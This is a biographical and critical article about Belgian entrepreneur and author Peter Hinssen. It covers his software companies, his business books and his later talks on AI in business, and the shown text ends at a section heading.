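# Peter Hinssen: Belgian technology entrepreneur, author and speaker

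## Engineering studies and software companies, to 2010

Peter Hinssen (born 23 August 1969) is a Belgian engineer and entrepreneur who now works mainly as an author and speaker on how technology changes business. Between 1995 and 2010 he helped found several internet and software companies, one of which, Porthus, went public. His books, business-school teaching and the innovation company nexxworks mostly came later.

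The best early account of Hinssen's career is in the prospectus that Porthus (2006) published when it offered shares to the public. The prospectus is a legal document, and its share tables and audited accounts are strong evidence. Its curriculum vitae of Hinssen is weaker evidence because he presumably supplied it, but a company selling shares has more reason to be careful than a speaker advertising on the web.

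### Alcatel and e-COM

Hinssen earned a master's degree in telecommunications and electronic engineering at the State University of Ghent, then joined Alcatel Telecom, part of a French telecommunications group. He helped design and build a video-on-demand server at the company's Multimedia Research Centre. He later worked on interactive television trials for the Bermuda Telephone Company and British Telecom.

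A video-on-demand server sends each household its own film when the viewer asks for it, whereas a broadcaster sends one signal to every household. The server has to read many films, or many points in the same film, from its disks at once and deliver each stream at a steady rate, because late data freezes the picture. At 1.5 megabits per second, a common rate for compressed video in the early 1990s, a hundred viewers need 150 megabits per second. Alcatel's system ran over ATM (asynchronous transfer mode), a network technique that cuts data into small cells of equal size and, unlike the ordinary internet at the time, could reserve capacity for each connection.

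At the start of 1995 Hinssen left Alcatel and founded e-COM Interactive, an internet and e-commerce consultancy in Ghent. Its clients included the courier DHL, the bank ING, the interbank messaging network SWIFT, Sony Europe, Volvo, the telephone company Belgacom and Alcatel. Hinssen was responsible for large internet and e-commerce projects and for information systems, though the prospectus has no details of any single project. This work typically meant connecting a company's existing records, such as orders or shipments, to web pages that its customers or staff could use.

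Alcatel bought a majority of e-COM's shares in 1998. The firm became Alcatel e-COM, and Hinssen stayed on as chief executive. Alcatel was then spending heavily to catch up with the internet. According to Computable's *Alcatel wapent zich voor internettijdperk* (2000), it paid $4.4 billion in June 1998 for the American equipment maker DSC alone. In 1999 Alcatel e-COM took over Net It Be and grew to more than 300 employees.

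Peter Hinssen writes on his website that Alcatel-Lucent acquired e-COM, but Alcatel-Lucent did not exist in 1998. Alcatel Alsthom shortened its name to Alcatel on 31 August 1998 and merged with the American firm Lucent only at the end of 2006. Using the buyer's later name is a minor error. More importantly, the recorded purchase was of a majority stake, not the whole company. Alcatel may have bought the rest later, but the prospectus contains no information about that or the price.

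Hinssen moved to Alcatel's Paris headquarters in 1999 as vice-president for marketing and business development of its software and services arm. From 2000 he was an entrepreneur in residence at the management consultancy McKinsey & Company, a post in which an experienced founder advises a firm and its clients. He evidently held this post alongside his own companies, although his website places it between start-ups. Porthus already existed when the residency began, and his curriculum vitae of October 2006 still listed the post as current.

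### Streamcase

Hinssen describes Streamcase, a Ghent online video company, as his second venture and writes that Belgacom acquired it. The independent record supports only a minority investment. In an undated article, the trade site Streaming Media reported that Belgacom's venture capital fund had invested €1 million for 20% of the shares, which implies a company value of €5 million. The founders, partners and employees kept the other 80%. Luc De Clerck spoke for Streamcase as managing partner. The article does not name Hinssen, and his 2006 curriculum vitae does not mention Streamcase.

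He may have been one of the unnamed founders, and Belgacom may have bought the remaining shares later. The evidence for both points is his own account.

The company's software let broadcasters put video online without specialist staff. The Belgian business channel Kanaal Z used it to update the broadcasts on its site, which drew about 600 visitors on the first day, according to Streaming Media's *Belgian Business News TV Station Goes Web*. A product called Eyeshape could also synchronise video with text or slides, publish it on a chosen date and archive it afterwards. Streaming Media's *Streamcase Eyeshape of market* lists among the clients Holland Media Group, the largest commercial broadcaster in the Netherlands, and the bank KBC, which used the software for internal training films.

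### Porthus and on-demand software

Hinssen, Luc Burgelman, Frank Hamerlinck, Lieven Van Brackel and Gert Vermeyen incorporated Porthus on 18 November 1999 under the name EurASP. Each took 30,000 shares, and together they put in €74,368. The company's list of milestones names only the first three as founders, perhaps because Van Brackel and Vermeyen had both sold their shares by April 2006.

Burgelman, who came from the steelmaker Corus, looked after finance and sales before he became chief executive in 2001. Hamerlinck came from Volvo and ran technology and operations. Both, like Hinssen, had engineering degrees from Ghent. Burgelman and Hamerlinck ran the company day to day, while Hinssen, a founder and one of the larger shareholders, advised the company and chaired its board, where he held the casting vote. He was not one of the five executives who managed the business, although from July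 2001 Porthus could also hire him for individual projects through his management company, Newton Engineering.

The "ASP" in the first name stood for application service provider, an early term for a supplier of on-demand software. The supplier hosts the software, and customers use it over the internet, paying per user or per transaction. Until then, a company usually bought a licence, installed the program on its own machines and employed people to keep it working. An on-demand supplier took over the machines, backups and monitoring, and the customer paid out of its operating budget instead of investing up front.

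In Porthus's early years, connections were slow and few programs were suited to remote use. By the company's own account, the industry picked up only from 2003. Porthus began with general services, such as applications for the personnel-services firm Securex and for accountants. In 2003 it bought TIE Belgium, which specialized in linking the computer systems of different companies, and data exchange between businesses became its main field.

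Porthus sold, for example, a service for filing customs declarations. The customs authorities of Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany each ran a different system, so a company trading in all three would have had to build and maintain three connections. Porthus offered a single connection to a central platform. An exporter would send shipment data in its own format, and the platform's software would convert them to the format of the right authority, file the declaration and handle the messages that followed. Deloitte contributed knowledge of customs rules, and KSD Software supplied conversion modules. The European Union created demand by requiring companies to start adopting electronic declarations from January 2007 and to comply fully by the end of 2011.

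At the time of the flotation this customs service was still in development, but Porthus already ran the same kind of hub in retail. For one large clothing supplier, it connected more than 120 distributors, wholesalers and dealers, translated their various message formats into the supplier's own and handled over 50,000 transactions a month. It charged per transaction for such traffic and per user per month for hosted applications. Contracts for these hosted services ran for three to five years on average, and such recurring income made up about 45% of revenue in 2006. The rest came largely from projects, each of which Porthus had to win separately.

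### The flotation and the sale to Descartes

Porthus was growing but barely profitable when it went public. Net revenue rose from €7.05 million in the year to June 2004 to €10.7 million in the year to June 2006, and a loss of €91,000 became a profit of €216,000, about 2% of revenue. Ten customers accounted for more than a third of sales.

The prices people paid for the shares over the years can also be calculated from the amounts and share numbers in the prospectus. The prices here are adjusted for the October 2006 split, which turned each share into three.

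| Date | Transaction | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | Five founders incorporate the company | €0.17 |
| Early March 2000 | Founders and other individuals invest | €2.22 |
| April 2000 | Investment firm Rendex and insurer Mercator invest | €8.43 |
| March 2001 | Securex invests | €13.92 |
| November 2001 | Existing investors add money | €5.92 |
| September 2005 | Vermeyen sells to colleagues | €2.00 |
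| February 2006 | Van Brackel sells to colleagues, including Hinssen | €2.23 |
| October 2006 | Flotation | €9.75 |
| March 2010 | Sale to Descartes | €12.50 |

Up to 2001, the share price rose and fell with the internet boom and its collapse. Securex's shares carried a right to extra shares if the company later sold stock at a lower price. Securex used that right in December 2001, which reduced its effective price per share to €5.92. The low prices of 2005 and 2006 come from private sales by two departing founders, when the shares had no public market.

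Porthus floated on Alternext Brussels, a market with lighter rules than the main exchange. Investors bought 884,614 shares at €9.75 each, for a total of €8.6 million. The company issued 769,230 of these as new shares and received about €7.5 million for them, before costs, which it had estimated at €933,000 for a full offering. It planned to spend 40 to 45% of the net proceeds on research and development, a similar proportion on growth, and the rest on debt and working capital. Rendex, its affiliate Rendex ICT and Mercator, but not Hinssen, sold the other 115,384 shares from existing holdings for €1.1 million.

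The offer closed on 24 October, ten days ahead of schedule, and trading began on 27 October, according to Euronext's *Résultat de l'offre* (2006). The shares ended their first day at €10.25, valuing the company at €22.8 million, the exchange-news site Mondo Visione reported.

Before the split, Hinssen held 45,779 of the 484,306 shares, or 9.5%, the same number as Burgelman. He also had 12,000 warrants, rights to buy further shares at a fixed price. The split turned his shares into 137,337, worth €1.34 million at the flotation price, and the issue of new shares reduced his stake to 6.2%. If everyone in each round paid the same price, he had spent about €157,000 on those shares since 1999.

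Three years later, Porthus had doubled its net revenue. Supply & Demand Chain Executive (2009) reported €22.4 million for fiscal 2009, which implies growth of about 28% a year. Porthus had forecast 15 to 20%, but the totals don't separate growth in the existing business from growth through acquisitions, so they can't cleanly test the forecast. The bet on customs still looks sound, since software and services for international trade brought in 65% of 2009 revenue.

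In December 2009 Descartes Systems Group, a Canadian supplier of logistics software, offered €12.50 a share for Porthus, or roughly €30 million in all. The price was about 20% above the last market price. Hinssen and Burgelman backed the bid in a joint statement. Descartes held 96.17% of the shares by 19 March 2010 and all of them the following month, according to Field Technologies Online's *Descartes Completes Acquisition Of Porthus* (2010). Burgelman and Hamerlinck became senior vice-presidents of Descartes. The completion notice mentions no post for Hinssen.

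An investor who bought at the flotation and held the shares until Descartes bought the company made 28% before any dividends, or between 7 and 8% a year, over a period that included a financial crisis. Revenue grew much faster than the share price, so while the flotation valued Porthus at about twice its annual revenue, Descartes paid only about 1.3 times. Hinssen's proceeds are not on record, but if he still had the shares he held in 2006, he received €1.72 million for them.

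### Across

It is unclear when Hinssen founded Across, his other company of these years. In October 2015 the Belgian IT services firm Delaware Consulting (2015) announced that it was buying all the shares of Across Technology, a consultancy with 15 employees that advised chief executives and heads of IT, personnel and marketing on technological change. Delaware wrote that Hinssen had established it in 2009, but the Porthus prospectus of 2006 already described him as the founder of A-cross Communications and managing partner of a company named A-cross.

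Delaware Consulting described Across Technology as one division of Across Group, which had more than 100 consultants, so 2009 is more likely the year the division began than the year Across itself did. Hinssen's group therefore sold only a small part of itself. The deal was also small for Delaware, which employed more than 1,100 people and had annual revenue of around €130 million, according to Computable's *Delaware Consulting koopt Across Technology* (2015). Neither account gives a price. All 15 of the division's employees moved to Delaware, and Hinssen joined the board of its international parent as an independent director.

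## Books, teaching and the founding of nexxworks, 2008 to 2022

Hinssen was still chairman of Porthus when he began writing about management. He published five business books between 2008 and 2020, and in all five he argues that large companies react too slowly to new technology. The books differ mainly in what he blames for this, which was the divide between the IT department and the rest of the company in 2008 and had become the way managers spend their week by 2017.

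In a 2019 *Interview Of The Week* with The Innovator, an online magazine about digital business, Hinssen explained why he had moved from start-ups to advising corporations. He said that after 15 years of using technology to build something new, he was "flabbergasted" to find that IT staff at large companies were slowing things down.

### From the IT department to the whole company

In *Business/IT Fusion* (2008), Hinssen attacks "alignment", the standard advice that an IT department should fit its plans to the needs of the business. John Henderson and N. Venkatraman had set out the best-known version of that advice 15 years earlier. Hinssen, who had worked with Henderson, told the Dutch journalist Teus Molenaar (2009), in *Alignment gaat nooit lukken* ("Alignment will never work"), that alignment defeats itself because a company must first treat IT and the business as separate islands. Managers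 then see IT as a cost they can't control, and the IT staff learn to take orders. Hinssen compared such a department to a waiter and said the company needs a maître d'hôtel, who runs the dining room and has a say in important decisions.

Hinssen's example was Procter & Gamble, which by his account had about 7,000 IT staff some five years earlier. A new head of IT, Filippo Passerini, outsourced the routine work to HP and transferred 5,000 of the staff with it. He then abolished the department and moved the remaining 2,000 into the business, so that someone who worked on systems for Pampers now sat with the Pampers team. Within three or four years, Hinssen said, they had stopped waiting for orders and become central to the company's innovation. He gave no figures for the benefit. Because most of the IT staff had left, it is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from moving the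 rest into the business.

Hinssen also wanted IT departments to market themselves inside the company, and heads of IT to stop reporting to the finance director, because that arrangement keeps IT classified as a cost. He still recommended Henderson and Venkatraman's older model as a way for a company to work out where it stood.

In *The New Normal* (2010), Hinssen shifted his focus from the IT department to the customer. He thought the digital revolution was about halfway through. The previous 25 years had put technology into consumers' hands, and he expected it to become an ordinary part of life over the next 25. People who take technology for granted notice it mainly when it fails, so he predicted "zero tolerance for digital failure" and customers who would no longer accept limits on price, timing or convenience.

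Hinssen's own firm, Across Technology, published *The new normal* (Hinssen and Chellam, 2010), according to the book's library record. The biographical note with Molenaar's interview dates the founding of Across to 2005, which fits the Porthus prospectus better than Delaware's date of 2009. The book's advice is broad. Hinssen put five questions to businesses, including "What is your digital loyalty strategy?" and "What is your long tail mechanism?" Pro Carton, a trade body for cardboard packaging, reprinted all five in a press release that also recommended the carton as a "dialogue partner" for customers.

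The halfway idea comes from the S-curve, the usual graph of how a technology spreads. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the market fills. In the simplest version, the speed of adoption is proportional to the share of people who have the technology multiplied by the share who don't. That product is 0.09 when 10% have it, 0.25 when half do, and 0.09 again at 90%, so growth is fastest at the halfway mark and then slows. In *Reinventing your business for a connected world* (2016), Hinssen illustrated the curve with home computers. At first only enthusiasts owned an Apple II or a Commodore 64, "then the market caught fire", and eventually digital was the norm and analogue the exception.

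This is hard to reconcile with his other main claim, that change keeps accelerating. If digital technology was halfway up its curve in 2010, its spread should have been slowing ever since. Hinssen answered, under the heading "What I Got Wrong in The New Normal", that digital was "just the appetiser" and that many other markets would flip in the same way. The overall pace could keep rising if new curves start as old ones flatten, but a company could then learn little about the pace it faces from one technology's position on its curve.

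The flip became the subject of *The Network Always Wins*. Hinssen's website dates the book to 2014, when it was available only at his talks, in a trial version. The McGraw Hill edition reached European bookshops in late April 2015, according to nexxworks' *Peter Hinssen launches new book 'The Network Always Wins'* (2015). Hinssen argues that information travels faster through a network than up and down a hierarchy. Once customers are connected to each other, they react faster than a conventional company can make decisions, and a newcomer with little money can reach them. He concludes that a company that wants to keep up must become a network too.

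The last step is the weakest, because a company could respond faster to a networked market without copying its structure. Hinssen named MasterCard, AstraZeneca and W.L. Gore, the maker of Gore-Tex, as companies that already worked as networks, but the launch announcement includes no comparison of them with hierarchical competitors. He also used physics to support his argument, as in the chapter "Speed, and Why the Theory of Relativity Matters" in McGraw Hill's *The Network Always Wins*. Britain's Chartered Management Institute shortlisted the book in the Management Futures category of its 2016 awards.

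### The Day After Tomorrow

In his fourth book, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2017), Hinssen replaced the physics of his earlier work with a model so simple, he writes, that some people will call it naive. "Today" is current work. "Tomorrow" is next year's budget and sales targets. The "Day After Tomorrow" is the more distant future, when new ideas and technologies change the rules of a market.

Hinssen had been asking companies how they divided their time, money and people among today, tomorrow and the day after tomorrow. In *Why organizations have to think about the day after tomorrow* (2016), he reported that most gave 70%, 20% and 10% as the ideal. When they measured what they actually did, the split was more like 93%, 7% and 0%.

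| | Ideal | Hours | Actual | Hours | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 28 | 93% | 37.2 | −9.2 hours |
| Tomorrow | 20% | 8 | 7% | 2.8 | +5.2 hours |
| Day After Tomorrow | 10% | 4 | 0% | 0 | +4 hours |

Across ten managers, the four hours add up to one person's full working week. Reaching the full split is harder, because each manager must give up 9.2 hours of present work, about a quarter of it. nexxworks sets only the last figure as a rule, saying that a business should spend at least 10% of its time on the Day After Tomorrow.

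Neither set of numbers is a research finding. Hinssen says he has observed hundreds of companies, but he doesn't describe his sample or method, or say how much companies varied around the 93%. Reviewers have also presented the 70/20/10 split differently from his 2016 article, which reported it as the answer companies gave him, though he agreed they would be "just fine" if they kept to it. *The Day after Tomorrow* (2017), a review by the International Association of Department Stores (IADS), presented the split as his own prescription, and IADS's *Book Review* (2026) described it as a "portfolio model" for boards.

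The argument for spending 10% of a company's time on the distant future is that a few such ideas can be worth more than everything else the company does. As examples, Hinssen cites long-term bets he admires at Google, SpaceX and the farm-machinery maker CLAAS, which launched a venture called 365FarmNet. To judge whether the 10% is a good investment, one would also need to look at the companies that spent that much time on the future and got nothing for it.

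In the book's introduction, Hinssen argues from his own experience. When he was a young engineer at Alcatel, his boss told him that the World Wide Web was for children, and he resigned the same afternoon. Alcatel later bought the company he had founded. By his account, its rules and procedures made life there unbearable within months, and it dismissed him after he threw a French financial controller out of his office in a row about company cars. He draws two of the book's questions from these experiences: why large companies miss new technology, and why they buy start-ups only to ruin them.

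Parts of Hinssen's story are hard to reconcile with the record. He writes that Alcatel barred him from working in IT, online business or telecoms for a year, and that McKinsey saved him from spending it gardening. But the Porthus prospectus places him at Alcatel's headquarters in 1999 and among the founders of Porthus that November. A one-year ban that began in 1999 or later would have covered the founding of an internet software company. Perhaps the ban had exceptions, but he doesn't mention any, or Porthus. The introduction also promises readers a "brutally honest" online account of how his second start-up failed. By his own count that start-up was Streamcase, which his website presents as a sale to Belgacom. A failed company can still find a buyer, but the short biography mentions only the sale.

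The model depends on change getting faster, but Hinssen also includes the economist Robert Gordon, who denies that it is. Gordon argues that the great improvements in American life came between 1870 and 1970, with inventions such as electric light and indoor bathrooms. In the figures Hinssen quotes, American productivity per person grew by 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972 but by only 1.3% from 2004 to 2012. Productivity doubles in about 30 years at the earlier rate and in about 54 at the later one.

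Hinssen concedes the point about bathrooms and says he would love to see Gordon debate Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who believes change has never been faster. He then describes Singularity University, a Californian organisation that preaches exponential growth, and mentions that critics call it the "Church of Wow". A few pages later he says that things are certainly speeding up, citing the doubling of transistors on a chip and how quickly social media and cloud computing became ordinary. Gordon could accept all of that evidence, because his claim is about what people produce, which Hinssen does not address.

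### The Phoenix and the Unicorn

By 2019 Hinssen's corporate audiences were asking him for an example of a hundred-year-old company in their own industry that had transformed itself. He wrote *The Phoenix and the Unicorn* (2020) in response. A unicorn is a young company that has grown very fast, and a phoenix is an established one that reinvents itself repeatedly. Hinssen told The Innovator that most companies will never be unicorns but can become phoenixes.

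He listed five conditions: a sense of urgency, a clear vision, the right mindset, executive support, and an ambition that everyone in the company shares. A company will struggle if it lacks one of these and find the change nearly impossible if it lacks two. According to John Dore's review, *Wave Your Arms*, Hinssen adapted the list from Costas Markides of London Business School and applied it to Walmart after the fact.

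In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2020), Hinssen described how Walmart responded to Amazon. Walmart had long known about Amazon but assumed it would stay online, and became alarmed only when Amazon bought Whole Foods, a chain of physical supermarkets. Walmart needed a plan that used its almost 5,000 American stores, so it let customers order online and collect in person. It shifted its promise to shoppers from the lowest price towards saving time. It also backed the people it hired to change things, whereas in many companies, Hinssen said, such people spend 99% of their energy fighting colleagues.

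The story is clear, but it is weak evidence for the five conditions. Hinssen picked companies that had already recovered, and anyone looking back at a success can find urgency and vision in it. A real test would also look for companies that met all five conditions and still failed. Walmart is also a customer. Dore writes that Hinssen had advised it for years, and nexxworks lists it as a project client.

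The book has more practical advice than the earlier ones, including exercises in each chapter. In its "hourglass" model, leaders look widely for opportunities, narrow them down through experiments, and then give those that remain enough money and people to grow. Hinssen also sorts innovation into four types (product, market, service and business model) and illustrates all four with Disney. In 2019 he had credited Disney's recovery to its purchases of Pixar, Marvel and Lucasfilm and its move into streaming. A company reinventing itself must stay near its core business, and Colgate's venture into "Kitchen Entrees", which Dore calls bizarre, obviously went too far.

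Hinssen was gloomier about Europe, telling The Innovator that he didn't see many "shining examples" there, though Philips might become one through healthcare. Yet the companies in nexxworks' description of his fifth business book, *The Phoenix and the Unicorn*, include Sweden's Volvo and the Swedish lock maker Assa Abloy.

Independent criticism of the five books is hard to find, so Hinssen has had little to answer publicly. Dore's review is warm, but Hinssen had guided him on a tour of Silicon Valley, and Dore calls him great company. The department-store association mostly summarises and offers little judgement. The consultancy ZN praised the launch talk for *The New Normal* and noted how well it matched the firm's own assumptions.

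### nexxworks

Hinssen launched nexxworks in July 2014 with Danny Van D'huynslager, a former chief executive of Celerant Consulting. Van D'huynslager became chief executive and Hinssen chairman. The company grew partly out of *The Network Always Wins*. Van D'huynslager said in nexxworks' *Peter Hinssen launches fifth company* (2014) that many large organisations did not realise "the AirBnB of their sector" would soon appear, and that by then it would probably be too late to adapt. The founders proposed to connect such companies with entrepreneurs and innovation experts who could help them relearn the speed of a start-up. An early event was a two-day "Disruption Day" that November.

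The company sells keynotes, workshops, bootcamps and tours of places such as Silicon Valley. Hinssen told The Innovator that it did not focus on consulting. It also brings together companies from different industries, because two drug makers would hesitate to share plans with each other but might both learn from a retailer.

Julie Vens-De Vos ran nexxworks for seven years, until Eline Lostrie and Matthias De Clercq took over as joint chief executives in September 2023. All three are current directors, along with Hinssen and Steven Van Belleghem, who wrote the closing chapter on customers in *The Day After Tomorrow*.

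nexxworks does not publish its turnover, but Companyweb's *nexxworks (SRL)* and Signumi's *nexxworks* reproduce other figures from its filed accounts. Gross margin here is roughly what remains of income after purchases and outside services, before the company pays its staff.

| Year | Gross margin | Profit or loss | Equity | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €38,388 | −€454,855 | €463,914 | 8.6 |
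| 2021 | €80,345 | −€522,066 | €511,848 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | €795,466 | −€93,286 | €418,562 | 11.7 |
| 2023 | €467,813 | −€313,508 | €105,054 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | €800,170 | €173,851 | €278,905 | 5.8 |

Nexxworks lost €1.38 million over the four years to 2023. The pandemic probably explains the tiny margins of 2020 and 2021, since the company sold travel and live events. Equity rose in 2021 despite a loss that year. The rise and the loss add up to exactly €570,000, so the owners almost certainly put in that amount. The company made a profit in 2024 with half the staff it had in 2022. The headcount probably leaves out some people who work for nexxworks, because the directors, including both chief executives, serve through their own companies.

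These accounts show that nexxworks is a small business, but not whether its customers benefit. It guarantees them new knowledge and "a sense of urgency to act", but Hinssen told The Innovator in 2020 that in 90 to 95% of his engagements he was there as "the corporate entertainment". He said audiences at these events enjoyed being frightened, as at a zombie film, and then went back to what they had been doing. Some companies invited him year after year, and when he asked what had changed, the answer was not much.

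### Teaching and advisory roles

Hinssen has taught at several business schools, but there is no sign that he has held a faculty post at any of them. His longest connection is with London Business School. In 2009 he was giving a two-day workshop there, "IT for non-IT people", which he had proposed himself. A course directory, Coursalytics' *Peter Hinssen*, later listed him as a lecturer on the school's Senior Executive Program, with sessions on disruptive innovation and "Day After Tomorrow Strategy". The most precise description available, though not from the school itself, is in Dore's review of the 2020 book, which calls him a guest lecturer of ten years' standing.

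There is less evidence for Hinssen's teaching at MIT. He said in early 2020 that he had been teaching there for two years, and his website names the MIT Sloan School of Management but gives no title or course. The source for the Stockholm School of Economics is *Peter Hinssen*, by his publisher LannooCampus, which gives no dates. LannooCampus also describes him as a lecturer at the business school of the University of California, Irvine. *Industry and Research Fellows*, from the university's Center for Digital Transformation, lists him more specifically as a Senior Industry Fellow, a title he shares with several technology executives, but gives no dates.

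Peter Hinssen writes on his website that he advises the boards of the bank Belfius, the newspaper group Mediahuis and the investment firm Ergon Capital on innovation and technology. He gives no dates, and advising a board does not necessarily mean being a member of it. According to LannooCampus, he also took part in Digital Minds for Belgium, a federal government initiative.

A 2017 award is firmer evidence of his standing in the Belgian technology industry. The trade publication Computable named him its IT Person of the Year, a title it had first given the year before to Dominique Leroy, head of the telephone company Proximus. Four editors drew up a list of 66 candidates, and readers' votes helped narrow the field to twelve and then to five, including Dries Buytaert, who created the web publishing software Drupal. The jury praised Hinssen's start-ups, his speaking and his enthusiasm for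 technology.

When Computable interviewed him a year later, Hinssen was proud of Belgium's young founders but worried about their future. Start-ups in China or the United States could expand across one large and fairly uniform market. A European company soon had to deal with another country's laws, language and habits, and Belgium often lacked both the money and the skills to help it grow. He welcomed a new Flemish fund of €150 million but doubted it was enough, and would have preferred many countries to pool their money. Otherwise, he feared, Belgium would pamper its start-ups and then leave them unable to grow. His own experience was slightly more encouraging, since Porthus had built a business on the differences between Europe's customs systems.

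## How AI became central to his work

Hinssen spoke about technology for years before AI became his main subject. A speaker agency's undated sheet, which includes his 2020 book, lists eight topics for his talks, and none of them mentions AI. He may have discussed AI under headings such as "The Future of Work" or "The Geopolitics of Technology".

That changed within months of OpenAI releasing the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Why content scientists are the new rockstars*, a June 2023 post for nexxworks, Hinssen wrote that generative AI, which produces text or images on request, now came up in every presentation, board meeting and family dinner. He joked that BC stood for "Before ChatGPT" and predicted that most of the business world would soon see that era as ancient history. He had adapted the post from a piece in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd.

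### Content scientists

The post was mainly about a new job, the "content scientist". Companies already employed data scientists to find patterns in orderly records such as sales. Hinssen expected companies to also need content scientists to organise their scattered Word files, PDFs and slides so that an AI system could use them.

His example was a large private equity firm that had just shown its top 400 people an in-house version of ChatGPT, loaded with information on decades of deals. The chief executive told him that the firm would normally have paid McKinsey hundreds of thousands of dollars for such research and waited weeks for it, but now got it in minutes. The firm insisted on a private tool because it feared leaks.

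Hinssen doesn't explain how the tool worked, but many systems of this kind split documents into short passages and index them. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and sends them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. If a drive holds four drafts of a contract and nobody has decided which one counts, the search may pick the wrong one, and the model will summarise it just as fluently. If nobody has set the access rights properly, a junior analyst may get an answer drawn from confidential board papers.

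The problem is real, though records managers and information architects already do some of this work. The evidence for the savings is weaker, because it is one chief executive's comparison of price and speed and doesn't cover quality. Hinssen was still discussing content science, among other subjects, at a Copenhagen conference in 2026, according to Dataklubben's *Uncertainty is not a bug, it's a feature of life*, a podcast episode recorded there.

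In the same post, Hinssen announced a "clear law" of AI: "the older you are, the less you worry about it." He based it on one talk to the leaders of a large law firm. The older partners found ChatGPT only moderately interesting, while the younger ones expected it to change the firm's prices and the speed of its work. Hinssen reasoned that the older partners would retire in a few years, before the technology could affect their income much.

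That explanation depends on years left in the job, so it would not cover a 64-year-old who has to work for another decade. It also leaves out worries unrelated to income, such as fraud or the prospects of one's grandchildren, which could easily grow with age. One law firm is too little evidence for a general rule, and Hinssen cites no survey. But the remark is shrewd about partnerships, where the people with the most say over a firm's investments may have the least to gain from a change that pays off after they leave.

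### The Never Normal

Hinssen's New Normal of 2010 had an end point, when people would take digital technology for granted, but his later term, the Never Normal, describes change without one. In a talk reported in nexxworks' *It's Chess on Steroids* (2025), he said that change had become so fast that "nothing new will ever feel normal again".

His main evidence was students' use of generative AI. A marketer who summarised the talk for nexxworks wrote that nearly all students had adopted it within two years. Hinssen's own quoted claim is at least as strong: "No thesis is written without AI anymore." Neither statement comes with a figure or a country. If "adopted" means having tried a chatbot once, the claim is plausible, because ChatGPT has a free version, runs in a browser and produces the kind of text that universities ask students to write. Regular use is a stronger claim, which would need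 to be tested with surveys of how often students use AI and for what. The line about theses is best read as exaggeration, since a single thesis written without AI would disprove it.

The example also counts against the Never Normal. If students really write every thesis with AI, they came to take it for granted in about two years, which is what Hinssen meant by the New Normal. He could reply that the tools keep changing, so habits formed one year are a poor guide to the next. The Never Normal would then be a claim about planning, that people get used to each new tool quickly but a company has no time to build a stable routine around it.

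In *The New Never Normal*, an undated podcast from the Information Security Forum, Hinssen compares earlier digital projects to cosmetic surgery and AI to open heart surgery. He thinks annual budgets and long-term plans no longer work. Leaders, he says, should learn to anticipate signals, stay agile, build resilience and use scenario planning, in which a company describes several possible futures and looks for decisions that would work in most of them.

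He also presents the surge in AI investment as a sign of a permanent "new climate". Investment is poor evidence of permanence. Hinssen saw this at Porthus, where the price investors paid for shares fell by more than half in 2001 as the internet boom collapsed. The internet outlasted the crash, and AI may outlast one too, but the evidence would have to come from how people use AI.

Hinssen tells companies to find their own David Bowie so they can spot signals early. *Who's Your David Bowie?* (2025), nexxworks' second report on the July masterclass, bases the idea on a BBC interview in which Bowie said the internet would transform society and the interviewer scoffed. (The company dates the interview to 1997, but it took place in 1999.) A company's Bowie is the colleague with strange slides and bold predictions whom others avoid at the lift, and Hinssen wants managers to let that person lead.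 But people remember the interview because Bowie was right. Many colleagues who make bold predictions are wrong, and Hinssen offers no way to tell beforehand which ones are right. Putting one in charge could therefore be much riskier than listening to them all.

The company's events don't always follow his advice on planning. nexxworks' *2040 Masterclass*, a one-day course in Ghent in April 2026, cost €1,290 and had AI among its three themes. The company promised each participant a roadmap to 2040, "ready to implement" on returning to the office. Hinssen says that kind of single fourteen-year plan no longer works, and a set of scenarios for 2040 would fit what he told the Information Security Forum.

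### *The Uncertainty Principle*

The Never Normal is also the subject of Hinssen's sixth business book, subtitled *Riding the Waves of the Never Normal*. nexxworks reported in July 2025 that he had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as "creative sparring partners" for his latest book, presumably this one. They helped shape ideas but did not write for him. The company gives no example of an idea that either chatbot changed, so it is hard to know how much they influenced the book.

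The publisher describes Hinssen's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2025) as a book about hope and progress that covers strategy, foresight, culture, appetite for risk and the changing nature of work. The description includes the line "Slowing down is not the answer," which refers to how humanity should respond to technological, geopolitical, social and ecological shocks. The publisher writes that fear and hesitation won't help and that people must move faster and make full use of technology. The description does not mention proposals to pause AI development, and the line is too general to count as Hinssen's position on them.

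Even as general advice, it doesn't account for the shocks on the publisher's list that come from technology itself, which moving faster could make worse. The endorsements don't help to settle this, because they come from people close to his professional world. Costas Markides, whose list of conditions Hinssen adapted for his previous book, calls this one "refreshingly optimistic". Peter Weill, who calls Hinssen an inspiring guide, chairs a research centre at MIT, where Hinssen says he has taught.

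### Jobs

In March 2025, Hinssen led a one-day AI Strategy Masterclass in Ghent with Mieke De Ketelaere, an adjunct professor at Vlerick Business School. His forecast there about work, quoted in nexxworks' *5 hard truths about implementing AI into your business* (2025), was that "maybe only 10% of jobs will disappear, but 100% of jobs will change."

He gives no date or country, so nobody can check the first number. It is also larger than "only" suggests. Belgium has about five million workers, so a tenth would be half a million jobs. The second half of the forecast is almost certain to come true, because almost any new office software changes a job a little.

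nexxworks adds its own slogan, that people who use AI will replace people who don't. Its best example points the other way. The drug maker Novo Nordisk, it reports, replaced a team of 50 clinical report writers with three experts who work with AI. That is a cut of 94%. If all 50 writers had learned to use AI, the team would still have needed only three of them. The other 47 may have moved to different work in the company, but the article doesn't say.

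The legal example is less stark. Junior lawyers used to spend hours searching contracts for risky clauses, and Harvey, an AI assistant for law firms, can now scan a contract in seconds. nexxworks says this frees the juniors for client strategy and preparing for court. That works if clients want enough extra strategy and court work to fill the hours. Otherwise the firm needs fewer juniors, and it can reduce their number without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer graduates. Hinssen similarly says in the ISF podcast that organisations can for the first time "scale intelligence" without adding staff. On that view, much of AI's effect on employment would be jobs that companies never create, which a forecast about disappearing jobs could miss.

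In Copenhagen in 2026, Hinssen discussed why the future may belong to people who learn to lead AI and don't merely supervise it, as Dataklubben puts it. Leading AI presumably means choosing what a system should do, not just checking what it has done.

### Are companies that still experiment already behind?

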